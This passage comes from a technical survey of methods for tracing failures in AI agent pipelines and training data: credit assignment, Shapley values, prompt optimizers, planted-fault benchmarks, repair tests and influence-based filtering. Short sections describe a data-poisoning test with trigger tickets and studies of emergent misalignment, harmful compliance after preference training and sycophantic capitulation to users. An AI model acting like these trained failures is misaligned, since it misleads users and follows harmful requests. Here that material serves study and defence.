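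Credit became harder to measure in longer chains. The researchers split each message's continuations in half and checked whether both halves ranked the messages in the same order. With four alternative opening messages and four continuations of each, the correlation between the halves was 0.64 in the two-agent chain, 0.15 with five agents and 0.01 with ten, where the ranking was essentially noise.

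The main reason was that the first agent's choice of message made little difference to the final answer. Between the two-agent and the ten-agent chain, the variance in the alternatives' true values fell from 0.077 to 0.003, while the sampling variance only about doubled. By the paper's formula, a correlation of 0.5 would require roughly 65 continuations of each alternative in each half, instead of 2. This imprecision may do little harm if an opening message rarely matters, but rare, serious mistakes at the start of a long run would also take many continuations to detect.

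Chen, Sun and colleagues also used C3 to train a two-agent team, which solved 82.8% of a set of 500 mathematics problems. Training with a method that gave every message in a run the same score led to 74.5%, and training with one that used a critic led to 69.3%. This is evidence that better credit helps training, but it does not show that C3 finds the cause of a particular failure. Like redrawing a step, C3 assigns no blame to a mistake that the agent makes in every alternative.

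#### Removing an agent

Some methods delete an agent's message instead of sampling alternatives to it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses simplified comparisons of this general kind because repeated simulations take a lot of computation when agents write long texts. However, an empty message can put the next agent in a situation it would never normally face. Chen, Sun and colleagues prove that the resulting bias does not shrink with more reruns. The bias shifts the credit of every alternative at one point in the run by the same amount, so their order stays correct. But the shift can differ between agents, so it is risky to conclude from these scores that the finder did worse than the payment agent.

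### Dividing credit with Shapley values

Difference rewards do not add up to the team's total. Suppose the shop's pipeline has a retriever, which finds documents, and a planner, which decides what to do with them. On a set of difficult requests, the pipeline never succeeds. Correcting the retriever alone raises the success rate from 0 to 0.6, and so does correcting the planner alone. Correcting both raises it to 0.7. Undoing either correction in the fully corrected pipeline lowers the success rate by only 0.1, so the two differences add up to 0.2, while the total improvement is 0.7.

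The Shapley value divides the whole 0.7. It imagines making the corrections one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each part the average of what its correction adds. In general, for part i among n parts,

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all groups of the other parts, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the success rate when only the parts in S are corrected. With two parts, there are only two orders:

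| Order | Retriever's correction adds | Planner's correction adds |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever first | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Planner first | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Each part receives 0.35, for a total of 0.7. This is a fair way to share out a reward, but neither correction ever adds 0.35. Whichever correction the shop makes first adds 0.6, and the second adds only 0.1, which may not be worth the work.

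The same values also result if correcting either part alone achieves nothing but correcting both raises the success rate to 0.7. The first correction then adds 0 and the second adds 0.7, whatever the order, so each part again receives 0.35. A developer who sees only the Shapley values can't tell whether one repair would be nearly enough, as in the first pipeline, or useless, as in this one. To find out, the developer needs the success rate for each combination of corrections.

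*Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values for failures that need two mistakes. In its second synthetic model, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong. The method gave these steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct value of 0.455 each, and gave an irrelevant third step about 0. The paper's simpler method, which redraws one step at a time, gave effects that added up to more than the total, because preventing either mistake is enough to prevent the failure.

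The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of steps. Ten steps have 1,024 combinations, so testing each one with 20 reruns would take 20,480 runs. Methods therefore usually sample some of the possible orders. Dividing a loss can still take far more reruns than finding a repair, as it did in Sharma's simulated payment system.

Shapley values make more sense for distributing rewards in training, where nobody has to decide which single part to repair. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses them to reward members of language-model teams, and *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) divides the outcome of a run among its individual actions. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a three-member team that searches for findings and submits claims. Members 1 and 2 report the same correct finding, while member 3 makes only wrong claims. Rewarding members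 for their own success gives the first two full credit each for the same finding. Giving everyone the team's reward gives member 3 as much as the others. Shapley credit splits the finding between the first two and penalizes members for their own wrong claims. The split is straightforward here because the result consists of separate claims with known authors, whereas a refund is a single outcome that several agents produce together.

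### Passing written criticism back through a pipeline

Many developers cannot retrain the models in their agents, but they can rewrite the prompts, the instructions that each model receives. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this automatically in systems with several components. The method imitates how training passes gradients backward through a neural network, but passes written comments instead of numbers.

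In the refund case, a language model might first compare the payment with the correct amount and write that the payment was 20 euros too high. When then asked how the payment agent's input should have been different, the model might answer that the agent needed the current policy. When asked how to change the finder's prompt, it might suggest an instruction to prefer the newest document. An optimizer then rewrites the prompt and usually keeps the new version only if it scores better on a set of test tasks. The model can write these comments without a rerun, but they are judgements from reading the record, like those of the models that judge agent logs.

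Later methods decide where to send the criticism in different ways:

- *GEPA* (2025) takes the components in turn and asks a language model to work out from the record how the chosen component's prompt contributed to the result.
- *ADOPT* (2025) asks a model how the final output depends on each step, then uses the answer to divide the criticism among the steps.
- *NLPG* (2026) follows the recorded connections between components backward. At each one, a model can suggest a correction, pass more specific criticism to an earlier component, or stop.
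- *Optimas* (2025) trains a separate scoring function for each component, using the results of running the later components with different outputs. This comes closer to C3 than to written criticism, because the scores depend on what actually happened.

Criticism can easily end up in the wrong place. *TextResNet* (2026) describes three ways this can happen: the comments miss an error in a component's input, blame the component for that error, or blame the input for the component's own mistake. In the refund case, the second would lead to a rewrite of the payment agent's prompt when the fault lay in the search. *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026) reports that in long pipelines, even those with only 10 to 20 components, the comments can also grow too long or lose their useful content as they pass backward.

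#### Whether the criticism finds the fault

Researchers usually evaluate these optimizers by the final score of the improved system. A better score doesn't show that the criticism identified the right problem, because a general instruction to work carefully could also raise it. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the optimizer wrong answers to its training questions, which should have produced worse prompts if the method depended on accurate criticism. They found no significant drop in accuracy across science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic.

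They suggest that the optimizer mostly learns general advice, such as to reason step by step or to avoid answering "unknown", and rarely learns from the details of one question. The result is a good reason not to treat a higher score as proof of a correct diagnosis, but it doesn't prove that the criticism never matters. Even in the main trials, the test had only a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so it could have missed smaller ones. The experiments also did not test whether an optimizer blames the right component in a pipeline, because each prompt had its own optimizer even when the researchers improved two prompts together.

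A higher final score can also hide losses on individual tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, used four optimizers, including GEPA, to produce 16 modified agents for customer-service and coding tasks. They ran each agent eight times on every task. Every modified agent solved some tasks that the original agent had never solved, but stopped solving some that it had. One agent's average success rate rose by 5.2 percentage points even though it stopped solving ten tasks completely. Some of these gains and losses would appear even between two sets of runs of the same agent. But the researchers also found that combining a change with others could alter its benefit, as in the pipeline where the second correction added only 0.1. A score for the whole set of changes therefore cannot show which of them helped.

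Chu, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGrad*, come closest to testing the choice of component directly. They argue that earlier optimizers choose a prompt without checking whether changing it would resolve the failure. Their method adds a hint to one agent's prompt at a time, starting with the last agent, and reruns that agent and everything after it. The first agent whose hint makes the run succeed becomes the target for a new prompt. Across five benchmarks, a hint to a single agent resolved 186 of 244 failures. Giving hints to all the agents at once resolved only four more, so when hints could resolve a failure, one was nearly always enough.

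Chu and colleagues also measured how much this choice of target alone added to the final score. It added 1.44 points on a set of questions that require several facts and 3.84 points on a privacy task. Both gains are less than twice their standard error over three repetitions, so they are encouraging but weak evidence that better targeting improves the final system.

The hints also limit what the 186 successes can show. The hints usually draw on the correct final answer, and the last agent gets the first chance to use them. Chu and colleagues say they are looking for an agent whose correction is sufficient, not for the one responsible. In the refund case, the payment agent would probably pay 60 euros if a hint gave it the right amount. The method would then choose the payment agent's prompt for improvement, even though the finder had supplied the old policy.

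## Tests with deliberately planted faults

Two engineers may disagree about which agent caused a failure, because a hint to the payment agent can fix a run even when the finder supplied the old policy. If an engineer plants the fault herself, she knows where it is. For example, she takes a refund run that correctly paid 60 euros, replaces the current policy at step 3 with the old one, lets the agent continue, and sees it pay 80. She then gives the log to a localization method and checks whether it identifies step 3. She repeats this with a few hundred planted faults and calculates the method's accuracy as the share it locates correctly.

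Experts needed 84 hours to label the 184 runs in Who&When, but a program can plant thousands of faults and record where it put each one. Researchers in all four fields use some form of planted-fault test.

| Where the method searches | What researchers plant | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A small change to a working line | That line |
| Training data | Wrong labels or poisoned examples | Those examples |
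| Inside the model | A circuit of their own design | Its components and connections |
| Agent run | A wrong action or an altered message | That step or agent |

A method that finds planted faults may still miss natural ones. The most thorough study of this problem comes from software.

### Planted bugs and real bugs

Most early comparisons of fault localization methods used artificial faults. Some were mutants, the small mechanical changes that mutation-based localization also makes, and others were bugs that students or researchers inserted by hand. *Evaluating and improving fault localization* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2017) took ten published claims that one method was better than another and tested each on both artificial and real faults.

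The real faults were 310 bugs from Defects4J. For each bug, the researchers mutated the lines of the repaired program that the repair had changed. They dropped the 23% of mutants that no test detected, and those that took too long to analyse. This left 2,995 artificial faults in the same programs and places as the real ones, with the same tests.

The table shows each method's average EXAM score, where lower is better. If a fault involved several statements, finding any one of them counted as finding the fault.

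| Method | Artificial faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis (mutation) | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| Op2 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| DStar | 0.051 | 0.040 |
| Ochiai | 0.051 | 0.041 |
| Barinel | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| Tarantula | 0.057 | 0.043 |
| MUSE (mutation) | 0.078 | 0.206 |

Seven of the ten claims held on artificial faults, although most of the differences were tiny. None held on real faults, where four comparisons gave the opposite result and the other six showed no significant difference.

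The smaller number of real faults does not explain this. When Pearson and colleagues averaged the results for all the mutants that belonged to the same real fault, which left 310 results, the differences on artificial faults were still significant. Looking only at real faults on a single line, which should resemble mutants most, did not explain it either.

Planted faults gave the clearest unfair advantage to MUSE, which looks for mutations that make failing tests pass. Many of these faults were made with the same kind of tool that MUSE uses to search for them. If a researcher plants a fault by changing a + b to a − b, MUSE can change it back, and every failing test then passes. Almost no real fault can be undone by a single mutation.

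The reversal for Metallaxis is less clear-cut because it depends on the choice of score as well as the choice of faults. Metallaxis ranked a faulty line higher than Ochiai did for 168 of the 310 real faults and lower for 124, but some extremely poor results made its average worse. About 10% of real faults involve a statement that Metallaxis cannot mutate, which it places at the bottom of the list. A top-ten score is less sensitive to such outliers. On the full set of 395 real faults, Metallaxis and DStar each put a faulty line in the first ten 39% of the time.

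Mutants can still be good substitutes for real faults in other experiments. Pearson and colleagues cite a study in which tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, though 27% of the faults in Defects4J had no such link to the usual kinds of mutant. They also cite a comparison of five tools that look for bugs without running the program, whose average accuracy was 46% on synthetic bugs and 20% on real ones. Engineers can reasonably use mutants to check whether their tests would detect a change, but mutants are a poor way to choose a localization method.

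### Mislabelled and poisoned training examples

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* points out that wrong labels are common in training data from the web or from non-expert annotators. Finding them is an established use of influence scores. To test how well the scores do this, an engineer at the shop could change the amounts in 200 of the 20,000 refund tickets, fine-tune the model on the altered set, rank all the tickets by influence, and count how many of the 200 are near the top.

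An influence score needs an output to explain, but this test has no particular failure. A common solution is self-influence, the effect of an example on the model's loss on that same example:

self-influence of z = (1/N) · ∇L(z, θ*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ*)

For the model that summarizes 1, 2, 3 and 10 by their mean, the self-influences are 2.25, 1, 0.25 and 9. The 10 has the highest, as it should if it is a typo for 1. But the losses on the four numbers are 4.5, 2, 0.5 and 18, exactly twice as large, so sorting by loss gives the same ranking without any influence function. The two rankings can differ in a neural network, but a test on mislabelled data still shows little about an attribution method unless the results include how well sorting by loss does.

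Finding a bad example is also different from finding the one that caused a given output. A ticket with a mistyped amount may have had no effect on the 80-euro payment, because thousands of correct tickets outweighed it. The tickets from which the agent learned to trust the first document may all be correct, so a search for errors in the data would miss them. A ticket's influence, unlike the correctness of its label, also depends on the output, since the same ticket can make one answer worse and another better.

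Poisoning tests more closely resemble tracing a failure. Suppose the engineer adds 50 tickets that mention a silver ribbon and record a payment of 80 euros, whatever the policy allows. She fine-tunes several models with these tickets and several without them. If only the models trained with the tickets overpay when a customer mentions a silver ribbon, the 50 tickets together caused the overpayment, and an attribution method should rank them first for such a request.

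This test has two problems. A word search for "silver ribbon" would find all 50 tickets, so the test needs either word search as a baseline or poison that shares no unusual words with the request. Also, if 40 of the tickets would have been enough to cause the failure, removing any one of the 50 would change almost nothing. A method that perfectly predicted the effect of each removal would then score every ticket near zero and fail the test.

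### Models with a known circuit

Nobody can look up which circuit in a language model computes refund amounts. Tracr, a compiler developed by DeepMind researchers, avoids this problem by converting a short program written by a researcher into the weights of a transformer. The program specifies the circuit, so the researcher knows what it is, but the weights look quite unlike those of a trained model.

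InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains its models instead. Each part of a program is assigned to particular components of the model. Training rewards the model when swapping an activation in those components changes the output as swapping the corresponding program variable would, and penalizes it when other components affect the output. The resulting weights are more like those of an ordinary model.

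When the true circuit is known, researchers can calculate a method's precision (the share of the connections it returns that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct connections that it returns). If the true circuit has 100 connections and a method returns 80, of which 60 are correct, precision is 60/80 = 0.75 and recall is 60/100 = 0.6. A faithfulness score cannot distinguish between including wrong connections and missing correct ones.

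Geng and colleagues used ten InterpBench models in their study of misranked circuits and found that copying the listed connections could leave out signals the circuit needs. They therefore kept every outgoing connection of each listed component in the reference answer. If some of those connections carry nothing useful, a method that correctly omits them would lose recall.

The circuits they obtained this way had 72 to 587 connections and gave the same answer as the model on 97.33% to 100% of new prompts. Geng and colleagues compared each known circuit with altered versions of the same size. When the replacement values came from other prompts, the circuit that behaved worse scored higher on faithfulness in at most 9.3% of comparisons in any model, and the average loss of agreement with the model in those cases was less than half a percentage point. When the replacement values were zeros, the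 rate reached 77.2% in one model. In another it was 71.7%, and the higher-scoring circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average.

These results support using values from other prompts, at least for recognizing a correct circuit when it is among the candidates. Choosing between two altered circuits was sometimes harder. With the same kind of replacement, the worse one ranked higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of comparisons, depending on the model.

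A planted circuit is also a working mechanism rather than a fault. In GPT-2 small, a circuit reproduced nearly all of the model's correct answers but few of its errors, so a method that succeeds on InterpBench may still not find the components responsible for an overpayment. A closer test would be to build a model from a program with a bug and check whether the method identifies the component that carries the bug.

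### Errors planted in agent runs

*Who&When Pro* (July 2026) starts from successful agent runs. It replays a run exactly up to a chosen step, inserts an error, and lets the run continue to failure. The benchmark contains 12,326 such failures from 26 sets of tasks. According to Liu and Lu, the replay uses saved tool results and includes checks on the replay of browser sessions.

Two earlier projects also plant errors. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model corrupt the action at a randomly chosen step of a successful run, and keeps the new run if it fails. It also labels runs that failed naturally. For these, a model that has seen the correct solution proposes a correction at each step, starting from the first, until one makes the run succeed. Together, the two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled runs.

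*Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels the responsible agents and their kinds of mistake instead of the step. To plant an error, a language model alters either what an agent reads or what it writes, following a list of 14 kinds of error that other researchers had derived from more than 150 real failures. One run can contain several planted errors. The dataset has 9,533 failed runs.

#### Whether the planted error caused the failure

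According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *Who&When Pro* argues against how AgenTracer and Aegis generate the whole run again, because the part before the planted error can differ from the original. Suppose the engineer plants an error at step 5 of a refund run, but in the new run the agent also makes a bad search at step 3. The bad search may cause the failure, yet step 5 is labeled as the cause.

The objection is sound in principle, but nobody has reported how often the problem occurs. It also applies poorly to AgenTracer, which describes simulating only the steps after the change. Aegis fixes the random seed and sets the agents' temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token. That should keep drift small, although Pakhomov and Nijkamp got different replies to identical requests in their own test of a hosted model. Exact replay is the better design, but *Who&When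 Pro* does not report how often its restored runs match the originals either.

A run can also fail by chance after the planted error, even with exact replay. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time without interference, and an engineer plants 50 errors that always cause failure and 50 that are harmless. If she keeps only the failed runs, she will have about 55. The planted error did not cause the failure in about 5 of them, so about 9% of her labels will be wrong. Continuing each run several times with the original action would reveal the problem. Canale and Soulis use this kind of control when they test repairs.

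#### How often methods find the planted error

A single planted fault can be hard to find. *VERSE* (2026), which presents a method for improving the software around an agent, reports a test on 1,354 runs with one known fault each. The language model that diagnoses the runs identified the right kind of fault in 62.0% of cases. It identified the exact step in 36.9% and came within one step in 57.3%.

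Planted errors can also serve as training data, and the results give some idea of how closely planted errors resemble natural ones. Kong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on their planted failures. They then measured how well the model named the responsible agents, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

| Model | Planted failures (Aegis) | Natural failures (Who&When) |
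|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, before training | 35.8 | 49.9 |
| Same, trained on the correct labels | 76.5 | 51.1 |
| Same, trained by reinforcement learning | 49.7 | 54.4 |
| OpenAI's o3, not trained for this task | 40.3 | 53.1 |

Training on the correct labels raised the score by 41 points on planted failures and by 1 point on natural ones, so most of what the model learned was apparently specific to the planted errors. When Kong and colleagues trained for longer, the score on planted failures continued to rise, but the score on natural ones peaked after two passes through the data and then fell. They chose to stop at two passes partly because of that peak, so the 1-point gain may be slightly overstated.

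AgenTracer's results are more encouraging. When its 8-billion-parameter model had no access to the correct answers, training raised the model's step accuracy from 5.6% to 37.3% on the short Who&When logs and from 3.5% to 20.7% on the long ones. The training data included corrected natural failures as well as planted ones, which may be why more of the benefit carried over. The trained model beat Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, by 6 to 12 percentage points on test runs from AgenTracer's own dataset, depending on the subject. On Who&When, it was only 2 points ahead on the long logs and was 1.5 points behind on the short ones.

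### Failures that nobody would plant

If a run succeeds whenever the agent takes the original action and fails whenever the planted one replaces it, the planted action caused the failure. This is stronger evidence than an expert's prediction of what would have happened, but it does not show how well a tracing method will do on other kinds of failure.

Natural failures often have more than one cause. Yeh and colleagues note that several errors may compound in a complex task, whereas *Who&When Pro* plants only one. Researchers can plant more, as in *VERSE*, where two faults together made 81.0% of previously successful runs fail, more than either fault did alone. Callaghan and Fischer found that FLITSR cut the average wasted effort on programs with several faults by 30% to 90% compared with the best single formula. But when there are several faults, the researcher again has to decide what counts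 as a correct answer, especially if any one of them is enough to cause the failure.

Many natural failures also have no single faulty place. Pearson and colleagues cite figures showing that 76% of real bug fixes change several statements, and that 30% only add code. When a fix only adds code, the program has no wrong line to find, so Pearson and colleagues had to work out by hand all the places where a programmer could have inserted the missing code. Similarly, the agent in the refund run could have made the missing date check at any step between the search and the payment.

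The choice of faults also limits the test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 natural failures in systems with several agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. To imitate such a failure, a researcher would have to plant an error and make sure every later agent ignored the evidence against it.

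The same study found that 45% of the failures in the hand-built part of Who&When ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the run. The surrounding software then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. An earlier mistake may have contributed to some of these failures, but a label that has to name an agent cannot record the crash. A researcher who plants only agents' mistakes would never produce this crash. She would also never produce the refund failure in which the shop had not loaded the new policy into its document store, because that mistake happened before the run began.

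## Whether changing the located part repairs the failure

When a failure occurs naturally, the part responsible isn't known in advance, but an engineer can still test a diagnosis by changing the suspected part and checking whether the failure goes away. If the system is an agent, she again needs reruns without the change as a control. She should also try changing other parts, because one of those changes might fix the failure just as well.

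### One action in a failed run

Canale and Soulis built a benchmark, ReplayRCA, around the comparison with an unchanged rerun. A language model reads the log of a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The benchmark restores the simulated shop to its state before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the same agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score, in percentage points, is

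causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The diagnosing model cannot send the agent any advice, so the improvement has to come from the action and its result.

The test used 62 failures averaging 66 steps each. They came from small models that had failed the same task in at least two of three attempts and rarely recovered when restarted before their first irreversible action. The table shows seven of the results.

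| Diagnosing model | Success after the change | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | +51.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 53.5% | +48.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.6% | +45.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.7% | +42.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7% | +36.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5% | +32.3 |
| None (original action at a random step) | 27.7% | −0.6 |

Grok 4.7 did best of the 13 models, but none of the 78 pairwise differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku 5.5 gained another 15.2 points when run at its highest.

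The last row shows why the placebo matters, since restarting the agent at a random step with no repair led to success 27.7% of the time. Canale and Soulis write that the placebo removes this amount from every score, but the table shows much smaller corrections of 4.5 points for Grok and 11.6 for Fable. This makes sense because the placebo repeats the original action at the step the model chose, so if that action was the mistake, the agent makes it again. At a random step, the original action is usually harmless, and the agent gets a new chance to avoid the mistake later.

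Naming the last step scored well against the labels for omissions but was a poor way to repair these runs. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to act at the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. Agreement with other models was not a reliable guide to repair either. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth on causal repair but would have ranked first if models had been scored on choosing the step that most other models chose. The rank correlation between that score and causal repair was 0.43.

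One run of 44 steps shows that more than one diagnosis can lead to a repair. The agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models each rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five under the placebo. Two other models instead made the agent look up a particular order at step 34, which raised its successes from none to three. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42 and lowered the successes from three to none, so acting on a wrong diagnosis can do harm.

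Five of the 62 failures remained in every continuation, whichever model was used. Some of these five may combine several independent mistakes, which a single action cannot fix. The results come from one simulated company, and one small agent produced 41 of the 62 failures, so the size of the gains may not carry over to other systems.

#### Repairing a run while it is still going

In a second test, a supervising model received each irreversible action before the agent took it and could replace one action in the run. It had no information about whether the run would fail. Three of the four models that took both tests did about as well during the run as they had after it. The fourth, GPT-6.1 Sol, fell from 45.2 to 30.6 points in causal repair on the same failures.

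Sol's choice of repair may explain the drop. In 81% of its live interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, instead of correcting the pending action. The other supervisors did this in 41% to 48% of theirs. An agent that has read the right policy can still pay the wrong amount, so the success of an early repair depends more on what the agent does next.

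### Reruns that succeed by luck

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared targeted repairs with simply trying again. They collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems that do web tasks using the same language model. Some methods restarted the whole task up to three times, stopping at the first success. Others kept the recorded steps before a chosen point and made one attempt from there.

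| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart without advice | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Restart after the system reviews its own answer | up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Restart with advice from a critic | up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Continue from a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Continue from the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Continue from a suspicious step, with specific advice | 1 | 20.15% |

The last method used rules and a language model to look for symptoms such as repeated actions or a plan that contradicted the result. It then gave the agent an instruction that matched the symptom. It repaired almost three times as many failures as restarting without advice, despite having only one attempt.

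This is good evidence that specific repairs can achieve more than luck alone, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from finding the right step. The continuations from random steps received no advice about symptoms, so the comparison changed both the step and the advice, as Luan and colleagues acknowledge. Giving the same advice at a random step would separate their effects.

They also reran 54 successful runs three times each. 85 of the 162 reruns failed, and 39 of the 54 runs had at least one failed rerun. An engineer should therefore be careful about crediting a change for one success or blaming it for one new failure.

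#### Testing a diagnosis several times

*DoVer* tests diagnoses by editing the messages of the agent that directs the others. A language model splits the log into attempts at the task, each beginning with a new plan. For each attempt, it names a likely mistake and rewrites the plan or an instruction at that point. The system then runs three times from the edited message.

The method calls a diagnosis validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed. It calls a diagnosis refuted if the agents carried out the edit in at least two continuations and still made little progress. In failed runs from three sets of web tasks, the researchers tested 234 attempts this way:

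| Result | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Validated | 49 |
| Partly validated (clear progress but too few successes) | 16 |
| Refuted | 46 |
| Inconclusive | 123 |

Many tests were inconclusive because the agents did not follow the edited instruction. In one case, the edited instruction was to jump to the bottom of a page, but the web-browsing agent had no tool for that. One diagnosis that counted as refuted was that the agent had failed to find a file. The agent had already opened the file, and opening it again did not help.

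A successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right, because the agent might have succeeded without the edit. *DoVer* compared its edits with methods that revise the final answer or continue from the end of the run, not with unedited continuations from the same step. If an agent would succeed in 30% of unedited continuations, it would still succeed in at least two of three continuations about 22% of the time after an edit that did nothing. A failed repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was wrong either, because the run may contain a second mistake.

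The same researchers reexamined the labels of 29 Who&When runs that used GAIA questions and judged 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of those 14 runs, the log contained several attempts with separate errors. In five, two agents shared the mistake, and in seven, the researchers found no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one problem.

GPT-4o named the labelled step in 44% of the runs with certain labels and 24% of the other runs. For GPT-5, the figures were 53% and 7%. The groups are small, and the researchers had compared the labels with the models' answers, which may have drawn their attention to those that didn't match. Still, some of the models' apparent errors were probably errors in the labels.

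### Removing the training examples

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested influence rankings for emergent misalignment by removing examples and retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Another model judged the fine-tuned model's answers to 44 questions, most about other subjects. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned after the researchers removed a fifth of the examples. Each result with removed data comes from 12 training runs.

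| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful, according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| 20% least harmful, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers, correctly labelled all of the training examples unsafe, so the researchers ranked them by its confidence. The influence scores contained information that this ranking lacked. But removing the most influential fifth of the examples fell well short of repairing the model, which still gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time.

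No small group of examples was responsible for the failure. A model trained on a random 5% of the data was slightly more misaligned than one trained on all of it. Training on the most influential 5% gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and training on the least influential 5% still gave about 20%. Some examples have more influence than others, but many can cause the failure on their own, so it can still occur after a few are removed.

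A classifier may be enough when only some of the data is bad. In another experiment, Paulo and colleagues mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice. The classifier WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and filtering by its score changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering by influence.

Which examples were most influential also depended on the model. OLMo's own scores generally worked better for filtering its training data than scores computed on Qwen and Llama models. On the career and educational advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was sometimes negative, while between training runs of the same model it was 0.75 to 0.85. This is a problem for saving compute by reusing one model's influence scores on another, at least for this behaviour.

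#### Looking for a trait instead of an answer

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the output in the influence formula with a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as being "evil". The score then estimates how much a training example strengthens that direction, which should make it less sensitive to shared words. The paper tests the method on four datasets, each with equal numbers of harmless and misaligned examples. Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining reduced the trait more than filtering by ordinary influence scores did.

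A much simpler method measured only how strongly each training example activated the direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. It worked well when the training examples resembled the test questions, but when the training data instead contained mathematical mistakes, it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

Kowal and colleagues also tested whether filtering real conversation data made the model less capable. Training on all of the data raised the model's score on a test of conversation and instruction following from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. When trained on only the 5% of examples that the simple method ranked safest, the model again scored 67 on the capability test, with an "evil" score of 0.8. The trade-off was therefore small in this case, but the harm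 that filtering had to remove was also small.

#### A failure from ordinary post-training

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, studied a failure that arose during the normal training of OLMo 2 7B, whereas most filtering studies begin with data that researchers know to be bad. The model learned to comply with harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It had refused the same requests before direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

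Xiao and Aranguri computed the average difference in activations between answers that complied and answers that refused. They then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference in activations between each pair's two answers matched the direction of this average. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

| Change before retraining | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects measured |
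|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs | 63% | No loss in mathematics or instruction following, and no increase in needless refusals |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | Small loss in mathematics |
| Remove data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% | No loss in mathematics |

Of these three tests, removal gives the clearest evidence about whether the original pairs caused the harmful answers. Swapping the answers also teaches the model to refuse, which would probably reduce harmful answers even if the original pairs had not caused them. So the larger reduction from swapping is not stronger evidence about the cause, though it is useful to a developer.

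In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the same method on another behaviour, giving up a correct answer when a user objects. The rate of this behaviour in OLMo 3 7B rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Removing up to 60,000 examples with Xiao and Aranguri's method had only a weak effect on it.

None of the examples seemed to show the behaviour. Only 4% had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in only 11. The cause appears to be how the developers produced much of the data. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the accepted answers, and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected ones. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on this part of the data produced a rate of 35%, and reversing all the pairs reduced it to 0.6%.

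Across 15 pairs of models, Blank and colleagues found that the more often the writer of the accepted answers gave in, compared with the writer of the rejected answers, the more often the trained model gave in. This is strong evidence that the difference between the two writers causes the failure, which ranking individual examples could not have isolated. Choosing different models to write the answers would make more sense as a repair than reversing the pairs, which is impractical because it trains the model to prefer the small model's answers, and those are probably worse in other ways.

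### Editing the model

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* asked whether finding where a model stores a fact tells an engineer where to change it. In this paper, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing, a version of activation patching with noise as the substitute. It has three steps:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. In the paper's example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
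2. Add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the saved activations at one place in the model, and see how much of the probability returns.

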